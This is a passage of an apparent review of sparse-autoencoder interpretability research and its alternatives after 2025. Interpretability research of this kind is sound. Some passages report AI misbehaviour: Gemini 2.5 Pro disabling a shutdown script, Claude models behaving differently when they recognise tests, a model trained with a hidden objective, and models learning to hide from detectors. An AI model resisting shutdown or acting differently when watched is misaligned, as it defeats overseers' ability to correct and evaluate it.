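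The second positive example in the position paper does look inside a model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) presents case studies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced the model's neurons with a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents, and added correction terms for whatever it failed to reproduce. For each prompt, they then computed an attribution graph, whose nodes are active latents and whose edges show how strongly one latent affects another. They removed the unimportant nodes and grouped related ones by hand.

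Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The graph showed latents for Dallas activating latents for Texas, which combined with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To check the path through Texas, the researchers suppressed the Texas latents in the real model and activated latents for California taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

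Other findings were harder to anticipate. When the model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. The researchers injected latents for a different final word in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. In another case, a latent that helped add numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Given the journal's founding date, volume 36 dates from 1995, and the model was apparently working out the year by addition. When the researchers swapped in a latent for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

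Probably nobody would have trained a probe for "adds 6 and 9 in journal citations", so this is a strong example of what Peng's team has in mind. The checks are also good evidence, because the researchers fixed their labels and groups before testing them and then changed the original model's output. Some checks are weaker than others, though, because some effects on other latents follow automatically from how the intervention works. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the output. Some interventions also had to be unnaturally strong. For example, turning a request for an antonym into one for a synonym took six times the usual activation.

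These case studies are selected successes, and the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. They show that sparse latents can reveal unexpected mechanisms, but they don't include a comparison with other ways of finding the same mechanisms. SAEs had done worse than other methods in such comparisons on probing and steering.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that neurons can explain a model's behavior about as compactly as SAE features. Neurons had done worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the output of a whole block of neurons, after the model has mixed them together. When Arora's team used the individual neurons instead, the set needed to explain a behavior became about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining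 gap with SAEs. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers held all but about 200 neurons at their average values, and the model kept nearly all of its preference for verbs that agree with their subjects.

The team then repeated the state-capital study on the chat version of the same model. It found small groups of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing them changed the answer. This took no SAE or transcoder, so at least one of the discoveries on the positive side didn't depend on sparse dictionaries. (Arora and Wu had also led AxBench, so the same researchers are behind two of the results that count against SAEs.)

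*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives a likely reason why neurons work so well. Many transcoder latents are close copies of single neurons, and in the later layers of several models these copies account for more than half of all latent activity. The remaining latents vary much more between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski had no obvious reason to favor neurons, since they worked with Anthropic, which had developed the cross-layer transcoder.

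They also found a task where transcoders are clearly better than neurons. They took 1,500 two-word phrases and chose the latent and the neuron that best detected each one. In the text where the chosen latent was most active, it responded to the right phrase 76% of the time. For neurons the figure was close to zero, even though their average AUROC was 0.988. This matters for discovery because researchers usually work out what a unit means by reading the texts where it is most active. Those texts may not suggest the phrase to researchers, even when the neuron separates texts with the phrase from texts without it.

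### What the distinction predicts

Peng and colleagues proposed their distinction to explain existing results, so the later studies test it better. Those studies support a weak version of the claim. The position paper says that SAEs have a "comparative advantage" at discovery. This could be true even if SAEs are never the best tool, as long as they compare better with the alternatives at discovery than at detection and steering. SAEs beat language models in Jiang's study and roughly tied with them in Kempf's, while they usually lost to linear probes at detection.

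The stronger claim, that SAEs are the best way to discover unknown concepts, is more doubtful. Kempf's tie, the losses on small datasets in Sengupta's study and Arora's success with neurons all count against it. It also isn't clear whether some tasks count as discovering unknown concepts. Google DeepMind's team used a latent to find the question-mark cue, which nobody had specified, but Kantamneni's team found similar cues with a linear probe, which needed labels for the main concept but not for the cue.

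SAEs might also look better at discovery than at detection partly because it is harder to show that another method does discovery better. Detection has labels, an agreed score and strong baselines developed over decades. Discovery usually has no list of correct answers, so researchers rely on language models to judge the results, and the baselines are newer. In probing, the apparent advantage of SAEs shrank as researchers built better baselines, and Kempf's improved language-model method may be an early sign that the same will happen in discovery. This can't be the whole explanation, because Movva's team tested its hypotheses on new data and Jiang's planted combinations had known answers.

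Anthropic's 2025 auditing game was closer to the situation that safety researchers care about. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had teams try to discover it. SAEs and analysis of the training data were among the tools that helped. However, semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, can explore that data without an SAE. The game therefore shows that an SAE can help with an audit, but it doesn't show that one was necessary.

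In a fairer test, researchers would hide many different behaviors in models and give each team one method, such as an SAE, individual neurons, a clustering method or a language model, with the same data and budget. They would count the behaviors each team missed as well as those it found, which Kempf's measures can't do. If SAEs lost by as much as they lose to linear probes at detection, even with plenty of data, that would count heavily against Peng's distinction. If SAEs found behaviors that every other method missed, especially ones that had not yet appeared in the models' output, that would support the distinction much better than any existing comparison does.

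## SAE research that continued after the announcement

Researchers kept working on SAEs after March 2025. For their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues collected 199 records and kept 138 studies of SAEs in language models, including some that extend to speech and images. Their yearly figures add up as follows:

| Year | Studies |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 |
| 2024 | 18 |
| 2025 | 53 |
| 2026, to October 12 | 66 |

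At that rate, 2026 would end with about 85 studies, 60% more than 2025. But submissions to the preprint server arXiv, where many SAE papers appear, have been growing for years, so part of the rise may just reflect general growth in research papers.

The survey warns that its figures don't measure growth in SAE research. It covers a selection of studies, not every SAE paper, and dates each one by the version it cites. For example, Heap and colleagues' study of random transformers came out two months before Google DeepMind's announcement but is dated 2026 because a conference published it that year. The figures therefore can't show whether the announcement discouraged researchers.

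Paper counts also measure activity, not usefulness. A paper in which SAEs lose to a simpler method adds as much to the total as one in which they win. The survey even includes Arora and colleagues' work on neurons, although that work weakens the case for using SAEs at all.

Research seems to have shifted modestly from building SAEs to applying them, though a selected sample can't establish this. The design of SAEs was the main topic of 12 of the 53 studies from 2025 and 10 of the 66 from 2026. The number of studies on speech and images rose from one to 11. Over the whole period, at least 64 studies mainly used or compared existing SAEs, while eight changed the method for setting how many latents an SAE uses and how strongly.

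### Why studies disagree about usefulness

Lamsiyah's team concludes that studies disagree about SAEs partly because they test different things. An SAE might recover the true features in artificial data, have latents whose descriptions predict when they are active, reveal steps the model really computes, or help with a practical task. Success at one doesn't imply success at another.

Results also depend heavily on details of the setup. On one artificial dataset with 128 features, TopK SAEs recovered 98.4% of the features when K was 20 but only 23.4% when K was 50. In a study of sentiment classification on Gemma 2 2B, F1 rose by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another.

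The survey also describes an easy way to get a misleading result when editing latents. If a researcher changes the latents from z to z′ and replaces the activation h with the decoder's output, the edit also deletes everything the SAE failed to rebuild. Any change in behavior could come from that loss. The remedy is to add only the decoded difference:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

This keeps the reconstruction error in place, although the edited activation may still be unlike any that the model normally produces.

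The survey's practical advice is similar to that of Smith's and Peng's teams. It recommends starting with a well-tuned linear probe for a known concept and, for steering, trying directions computed from ordinary activations before using an SAE. It describes SAEs as more compelling when one set of latents can serve many questions, when an SAE helps people discover something, or when researchers have shown that it is more precise or needs fewer resources.

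### Matryoshka SAEs and feature absorption

Smith and colleagues advised people who were still improving SAEs to work on known flaws such as feature absorption, and named Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Nanda was a co-author, so the work came partly from Google DeepMind.

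A standard SAE only has to reconstruct an activation with its full list of latents. A Matryoshka SAE also has to reconstruct it with shorter lists:

loss = ‖h − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h − ĥ₂‖² + … + ‖h − ĥₙ‖² + any sparsity penalty

Here ĥ₁ uses only the first few latents, ĥ₂ uses those and some more, and ĥₙ uses all of them. The earliest latents have to be fairly general, because they must reconstruct the activation passably well without the rest.

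The earlier example of the word "short" shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the shortest list contains only the "starts with S" latent, and the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular and have length 1. If the latent is inactive on "short", ĥ₁ lacks both components, for a squared error of 2. If it is active, ĥ₁ lacks only the "short" component, for an error of 1. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the error, a penalty it doesn't have in a standard SAE.

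The shortest list also introduces a bias, because its error would be lowest if the general latent tilted toward the specific words that most often accompany it. In this example, the tilt that minimizes its error is about 3 degrees if "short" makes up 5% of the S-words, but 32 degrees if it makes up half. The longer lists counteract this tilt because it makes the full reconstruction worse.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the Matryoshka SAE on artificial data in which specific features always appeared together with general ones. In a standard SAE, the general latent was inactive whenever a specific one was active, but the Matryoshka SAE avoided this.

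There is some evidence that Matryoshka SAEs have a practical benefit. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarizes SAEBench results on Gemma 2 2B, where they substantially reduced feature absorption and splitting. They were also usually best or nearly best among SAE designs at sparse probing and at removing chosen concepts and spurious correlations. However, the design takes more compute to train and doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will reappear in another training run.

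*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) later tested two small language models on the 113 classification tasks from Kantamneni's study and did not find this probing advantage. The best Matryoshka latent averaged an AUROC of 0.72 on one model and 0.74 on the other, compared with 0.73 and 0.75 for BatchTopK. Matryoshka SAEs clearly help with absorption, but their benefit for probing seems small and dependent on the setup.

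### Latents that miss similar texts

Absorption is only one reason a latent might be inactive on a text where people would expect it to be active. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), none of whom was at Google DeepMind, measured the problem regardless of its cause in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*.

"Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity" gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short texts that activated a latent and had it write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The method doesn't require a written description of the latent, so a bad description can't make a good latent look insensitive.

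The method depends on the generated texts being similar to the original examples. To check this, the researchers had people judge 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the intended latent. The judges rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate the latent, so most of the failures seem to be due to the latents rather than the generated texts.

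In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, most of the latents tested had good sensitivity. But a latent can have a high-scoring description and still stay inactive on most of what that description covers. Of the 1,347 latents with an autointerpretation score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

Only 6% of the well-described latents failed to activate on half or more of the new texts. The true rate could be quite different, though, because the researchers could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled. They excluded latents that were too rarely active or that needed more context than a short excerpt provides.

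Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider, both in Gemma Scope and across seven SAE designs. This counts against the hope that a bigger SAE will give a more complete list of features. The study helps explain why a single latent is often a poor detector, but it didn't fix the problem or test whether more sensitive latents do better on downstream tasks.

### Replacing the encoder with a search

Barin-Pacela and colleagues had found that their SAEs failed mainly because they learned the wrong directions, and that an older method, sparse coding, did better until the number of features grew large. Two October 2026 papers return to sparse coding, which searches for a good set of coefficients for each activation instead of computing latents in one pass through an encoder. Both teams used the search throughout training so that better coefficients could also lead to better directions.

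A small example shows why the search might help. Suppose two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (0.6, 0.8). Its projection onto the first direction is 0.6, which makes the first latent look partly active. A search can find that the second latent accounts for the whole activation and leave the first at zero. An encoder can learn to avoid one such mistake, but avoiding them all is much harder when thousands of directions overlap.

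Choi and colleagues choose the coefficients that minimize

½‖h − Dz − c‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

with every coefficient zero or positive. They then keep the active latents and recompute their strengths without the penalty, to undo the shrinkage it causes. A further penalty keeps latents that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction. Without these two additions, about 80% of the latents trained on the language model Pythia-160M were never active.

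The method recovered artificial features almost perfectly in all 16 settings, with up to 12,288 features in 768 dimensions. Standard SAEs did well in the easier settings but much worse when there were more features or some were very rare.

On real activations from two language models and two image models, the new method's latents were more consistent across training runs than those of six types of SAE. The similarity of their directions was 17.6% higher than the average of the six, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. In probing tests on the language models with five latents, the new method scored 0.78 and 0.79, while the best SAEs scored 0.80 on both models. More consistent latents could still make research easier to reproduce.

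Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) report clearer practical gains in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*. Their method, BeFOND, estimates the probability that each latent is present and updates these estimates repeatedly. When latents have overlapping directions, strong evidence for one reduces the estimate for another. They prove that when directions overlap, an encoder that reads each latent from one fixed projection generally can't compute these probabilities exactly.

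BeFOND also learns the directions differently. Normally, for the same error, a feature active on one input in 10,000 gets average updates a hundred times smaller than a feature active on one in 100. BeFOND divides out this difference, so it can learn rare features faster.

On Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND with about 524,000 latents reached an average probing accuracy of 0.789 using the best single latent, compared with 0.774 for both a Matryoshka SAE and Gemma Scope. BeFOND matched Gemma Scope after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with Gemma Scope's 8 billion. On the causal editing test, in which researchers change one fact about a city without disturbing others, BeFOND scored 0.827 and Gemma Scope 0.756.

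These are improvements over other SAEs, but the main results don't include a linear probe on raw activations, the method SAEs had lost to. The differences were also smaller with five latents. Korznikov's partly random SAEs had matched trained ones on causal editing, so a random control would make the editing result easier to interpret. Both sparse-coding methods need more computation per activation than an ordinary SAE, and neither team has shown that its gains carry over to much larger models.

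### When a few huge numbers hide the errors

Language models often produce a few extremely large activations, especially on the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) showed that these can make an SAE look much better than it is. In the middle layers they tested, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in activations lay along a single direction.

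An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets a high score even if it reconstructs everything else badly. If the direction holds 99.9% of the variance and the SAE misses a third of the rest, it misses only about 0.03% of the total. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

Huge values also distort estimates of which latents matter most, which researchers often make by switching off one latent at a time and measuring the damage. Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the SAE has to reconstruct (10, 0). One latent pointing that way could do it with a coefficient of 10. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) could also do it, with coefficients of about 8.3 each, because their vertical parts cancel. Switching off the first leaves (5, −6.7), which has a large vertical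 component that the original lacked. Both latents therefore look very important, though another training run might use an entirely different pair.

Delisle and Tan found something similar. In five models, an average of 44 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. In most tests, nearly all the damage came from the parts that no longer canceled.

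TopK limits only how many latents are active, so it doesn't favor either way of building (10, 0). The older L1 penalty favors the single latent because the coefficients then add up to 10 instead of 16.7. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 that recurred across runs rose from 6% to 95%. Researchers had moved away from L1 because it shrinks coefficients, but it had also been preventing this problem.

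Their main fix removes the dominant direction before training, has the SAE reconstruct what remains, and then adds the direction back. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred rose from 4–40% to between 73% and nearly 100%. Error outside the dominant direction fell by up to 34%. But the fix didn't make SAEs as a whole consistent, since 44–68% of all latents recurred with or without it.

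The downstream results are mixed. On four text classification tasks, average probing accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model. The researchers also used five of the top latents to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed, without reacting to changes in other nouns. The table shows how often this worked:

| Model | Standard ranking | Affected latents left out of the ranking | SAE retrained without the dominant direction |
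|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64–65% | 64–65% | 64–65% |

Excluding the affected latents from the ranking worked about as well as retraining, so a large part of the gain came from choosing better latents rather than learning better ones.

Gemma 2 models were the least affected. In Gemma 2 9B, 92% of the most important latents recurred even without the repair. Massive activations are therefore unlikely to explain Google DeepMind's harmful-intent result, which came from the chat version of that model.

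### Work that still aimed at reconstruction

Other researchers continued to treat better reconstruction as the main goal. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, replace the fixed function that sets coefficients to zero with one that the SAE can learn:

z = C₂ · max(0, P(a/C₁) / Q(a/C₁))

Here a is the encoder's output before this step, P and Q are polynomials, and C₁ and C₂ are scaling factors. This adds only 20 numbers to an SAE, and upgrading an existing one takes 4 to 25 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

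The team proved that its best possible SAE reconstructs activations at least as well as the best ReLU SAE with the same sparsity, because the new function can reproduce ReLU exactly. In experiments on three language models, the upgraded SAEs also reconstructed activations better than the ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs they started from.

The only downstream check was a sparse-probing test in an appendix, included to confirm that the change did no harm. The work is close to the kind that Smith and colleagues had recommended doing less of. The method may still be worth using because it takes so little compute, but nobody has shown that its more accurate reconstruction helps with a practical task. Delisle and Tan's results are also a reason to check where in the activation the improvement occurs.

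### Google DeepMind's release of Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, nine months after deprioritizing fundamental SAE research, Google DeepMind released a much larger collection of SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Some of the SAEs have about a million latents. The collection also has tools that follow features across several layers, including cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models.

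The release of Gemma Scope 2 was consistent with Google DeepMind's March decision to deprioritize fundamental research on tools like SAEs. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* restates that decision and expresses the hope that these tools would still be useful to others. McDougall and colleagues write that they made the collection in response to a "surge" of work using SAEs to study how models carry out complex behavior. They wanted to see SAEs used to debug strange behavior and trace computations, and were "less excited" about research into new SAE designs.

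The team built several earlier findings into the release:

- It used a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption.
- It added a penalty on high-frequency latents, similar to the one in the March post, and eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens.
- It fine-tuned the SAEs for chat models on conversations that included the models' own replies, which the original Gemma Scope had lacked.
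- It trained some SAEs from several random seeds, so researchers can check which latents recur.

The March post left it unclear whether the frequency penalty made SAEs better, and the new evaluations don't resolve this. McDougall's team measured reconstruction, how often latents were active, autointerpretation scores and how compactly the transcoders could explain a model's output, but did not compare SAE probes with linear probes. The team acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality, and lists finding downstream tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines as an open problem.

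Google DeepMind (2025) presented the collection to the public as a way for safety researchers to study problems that arise only in larger models. Its example was a latent for online scams and fraudulent emails. Neuronpedia hosts the demonstration, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). When Google DeepMind announced the collection, it also said that ARENA, which produces interpretability teaching material, would switch to it.

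Outside researchers Delisle and Tan found that in the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, the median error outside the dominant direction was about 2.1 times the total error. In the original Gemma Scope, the two were almost equal. Anyone comparing the two collections by their reconstruction scores would therefore need to correct for this difference.

### Continued work at other companies

Other companies continued to publish research on SAEs and related methods. Tillman and Mossing's monitoring study came from OpenAI, and Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of neurons with transcoders involved Anthropic. Both companies could use such methods on their own models, but both studies reported cases where a simpler approach did as well or better. The papers are evidence that research continued, but not that either company relies on SAEs in its products.

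Goodfire has a more direct commercial interest because it sells interpretability tools. David Chanin and Thomas Fel, two of the BeFOND paper's nine authors, list Goodfire as an affiliation. Chanin also helped create SynthSAEBench, one of the benchmarks on which BeFOND did best. These ties aren't a reason to dismiss the result, especially since Chanin's audit had criticized several SAE benchmarks, but a test by a team with no connection to the method or the benchmark would be stronger evidence. Vafaii and colleagues have released their code and trained models, which makes such a test easier.

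The developers of Alibaba's Qwen models released their own collection of SAEs, Qwen Scope, in 2026. The accompanying paper presents sparse features as "development tools" for language models, a more practical aim than listing every concept a model has. When Delisle and Tan tested these SAEs on ordinary text, the error outside the dominant direction was typically about 99 times the total error. The developers had left out activations with extreme values during training, and the difference almost disappeared when Delisle and Tan did the same, removing about 0.8% of activations. Because the developers didn't publish their exact cutoff, outside users have to choose their own.

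## Researchers who chose other methods

The Google DeepMind team explained its change of direction most fully in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on December 1, 2025. When the team deprioritized fundamental SAE research in March, it stressed that it wasn't telling everyone else to stop. But in December it called on other researchers to work differently. Within three weeks, the December statement had drawn two detailed replies, each defending another alternative to SAEs.

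### Judging research by tasks

The team wrote that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It now recommends starting from a real goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently during tests. Researchers then choose a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress toward the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering, linear probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new methods only if those fail.

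In one of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read the model's reasoning rather than its activations and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

Google DeepMind suggests that researchers explore freely for about two weeks, then look for an objective test of what they found that doesn't depend on interpretability concepts. For example, showing that a vector built from evaluation prompts changes how often a model resorts to blackmail is stronger evidence than finding an influential latent that seems to represent evaluations.

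The team used its own SAE research as a cautionary example. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. It thought it had learned little about whether SAEs could make activations interpretable in the first six months after Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study. It learned far more from tasks such as out-of-distribution probing and unlearning, where SAEs did badly. Overall, it thought SAEs were powerful for discovering things nobody expected, but that researchers who already know what they want to study are better off building a dataset for it. Peng and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction in June.

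As an example of discovery, the team pointed to a project it had supervised on why models make things up. Without looking for them, the researchers found latents that seemed to track whether the model knew facts about a name in the text. Steering with these latents could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have admitted ignorance, or claim ignorance about a simple question.

The statement cites one partial exception for known targets, a study in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information in text. But the SAE was outperformed when all the text was in English.

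The main example of a known target came from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this "evaluation awareness", made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector, though this is only one case. The Google DeepMind researchers wrote that in 2024 they would have predicted that SAEs would make such steering easier. They also noted that a vector like this could in principle represent misbehavior as well as tests, which would also raise the rate, but they doubted that this had happened.

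A commenter objected to the whole approach, arguing that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful. The commenter said Newton and Darwin couldn't have justified their work by its practical effects, especially within ten years. The team partly agrees and wants some of the field to do open-ended research, though its members disagree about how much. But it thinks too many researchers already choose such work because it suits their tastes.

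Others had given similar advice earlier. In August 2025, Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who had worked on AxBench, urged the field to look for methods that lead clearly from analyzing models to improving them. His essay, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), doesn't discuss SAEs. He wrote that he still couldn't point to a success story for interpretability in AI safety, but he wanted a serious long-term investment in interpretability alongside behavioral tests.

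### Models trained with sparse weights

Leo Gao (2025) published the first reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, four days after the December statement. In it he defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks. Gao works at OpenAI, where he had led the research on its 16-million-latent SAE, but he was giving his personal opinion.

Gao compares using simple methods to debugging software by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment reveals a little, and the overall picture can be misleading, whereas a real debugger exposes many wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that people who understand why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it's about to fail on a new kind of model.

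His preferred route was "circuit sparsity", which differs from an SAE in what it makes sparse. An SAE leaves the language model alone and describes each activation with a few active latents. Those latents can still depend on a great many earlier ones, so a short list of active latents doesn't guarantee a simple account of the computation. Circuit sparsity involves training a new language model in which most of the *weights* are zero. A neuron normally computes something like

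a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where the x's are its inputs and the w's are its weights. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs but only ten nonzero weights, a researcher has ten connections to examine instead of 1,000.

Gao measures progress against a well-known 2022 study of how GPT-2 Small predicts which name should complete a sentence. That explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens), each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. Gao and his colleagues could explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity in the sparse models with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

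Gao's team also used a slightly stricter test of whether a circuit is sufficient for a behavior. In this kind of test, researchers replace everything outside the circuit with average values and check whether the behavior remains. If the averages come from texts made for the task, the replaced parts can still carry information that all those texts share. Gao's team took its averages from the model's general training text instead.

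Gao acknowledges an important limitation of the comparison. The 2022 study explained an existing model, while his team built models to be easier to explain. Neurons picked at random from the sparse models were also much less interpretable than those in the selected circuits. Gao doesn't expect the method to scale to the largest models. He hopes for either a fully interpretable model the size of GPT-1, which might reveal patterns that help with larger models, or a way to connect a sparse model to a small part of an existing one.

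Gao and the Google DeepMind team agree that research needs measurable feedback but disagree about what to measure. Gao would replace a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations and check whether the model still works. This is much more demanding than an autointerpretation score, which tests a description but not whether the model could run on it. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. The Google DeepMind team would judge ambitious methods on the same practical tasks as other methods.

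One commenter doubted that full understanding was possible, because a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and answering even one question with certainty would mean ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The commenter also saw little reason to call the approach ambitious if Gao would settle for explanations that are only more reliable than those from simpler methods. Another commenter defended the approach, arguing that a model trained against a simple detector may learn to hide what the detector looks for, while a deeper understanding might let developers fix the underlying cause.

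### Splitting up the weights

Gao also mentioned parameter decomposition as a promising alternative. It works on existing models, as an SAE does, but splits the weights and not the activations. If W stands for all of a network's weights, the method looks for components that add up to it:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

Training favors simple components and is designed to minimize how many of them each input needs. Suppose a network has learned 100 facts and the method gives each fact its own component. On a prompt that needs only one fact, a researcher could remove the other 99 components without changing the answer.

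An SAE finds directions in the activations at one point in the network, and researchers then have to work out how the network uses them. A weight component is itself part of the network's computation and can span several layers. Weight components can also account for the whole network, whereas an SAE leaves part of each activation unexplained, but the components can still be hard to understand.

Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the method in January 2025. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including features stored in superposition, but it was hard to scale up. A second version later that year was meant to make it more practical.

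Even earlier, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. He thought people missed this partly because papers reported the damage on a linear scale. A rise in prediction loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because further improvements take far more computation as the loss falls. Gao basically agreed, and Nanda thought the problem seemed real but guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway. This discussion took place well before March 2025, and the three researchers later took different paths.

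### Models trained to explain activations

On December 18, 2025, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* replied to both Google DeepMind and Gao. It argued that the pragmatic approach put too little emphasis on how models build complex computations from simpler parts, and that full reverse-engineering was indirect and might be impossible. It proposed training an AI assistant to do the interpreting instead.

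The post's example is a system called a Predictive Concept Decoder. An encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder uses only that list to predict what the model will do. After training on a large amount of web text, the system learns to answer questions about the model.

The encoder resembles an SAE's because it also produces a sparse list. But an SAE's latents have to reconstruct the activation, including parts that may not matter, while these concepts have to help predict behavior. The post justifies sparsity only by the fact that people can inspect a short list, not as a way to undo superposition. It suggests that something more structured, such as logical formulas, could replace the list.

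Anthropic researchers developed a different kind of trained explainer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that keeps an SAE's goal of reconstruction but puts ordinary text in the middle. It uses two copies of the language model:

1. The first copy receives an activation h and writes a description of it.
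2. The second copy reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
3. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, trains both copies to make ĥ as close to h as possible.

Like an SAE, this method needs no labels. Researchers still have to describe an SAE's numbered latents, but this method writes its own descriptions and can use any text rather than choosing from a fixed list. Nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions for being accurate or easy to understand. The descriptions presumably stay readable because both copies start out as ordinary language models.

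In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative with training. They also helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release by revealing cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these cases with other methods. On an automated benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, those with the new tool did better than the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This matters because researchers in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game could find clues by searching the training data instead of looking inside the model.

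The tool's explanations may be fluent but wrong. Its developers acknowledge that the first copy could make its own inferences and describe something that isn't in the activation, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to the description. With an SAE, a researcher can at least look up which latents were active and switch them off.

A later critic of pragmatic interpretability used this method as an example. The critic distinguished learning how a model works from improving a score, and argued that judging projects by both will in practice mean judging them by the score alone. Methods that examine a model's internals have extra overhead, so they will often lose to methods that don't, even when they reveal something true. The worry is reasonable, but Google DeepMind's proposal partly addresses it because a proxy task can itself test understanding, for example by requiring researchers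 to find a model's hidden goal or predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behavior. The critic's point is stronger when the task is only to detect or suppress something.

Plans for trained explainers have since become more ambitious. In July, *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) set out a plan for Transluce, a research organization that studies AI behavior. Transluce would train one model on a large collection of experiments on another, then on oversight tasks with verifiable answers, and finally to answer questions such as whether the other model has a goal it wouldn't admit to. The plan isn't yet evidence that the approach works at that scale.

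### A return to neurons and probes

In 2026 several researchers went back to individual neurons, which SAEs were supposed to improve on. Arora and colleagues had shown that neurons could explain some behaviors about as compactly as SAE latents. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the much broader claim that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata had once found that evidence convincing.

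A central example is InceptionV1, an image model in which researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata blames the model's design and says weak research tools made the problem look worse. After later design improvements, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata believes the same is true of language models, but calls this a working hypothesis. If it is correct, researchers can study neurons without training an SAE first.

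A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons in language models are sparse, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that their activity is predictable. Tom McGrath, a co-author, had defended unsupervised learning in the March 2025 exchange on X. Studying neurons fits that view because researchers don't have to choose a concept beforehand.

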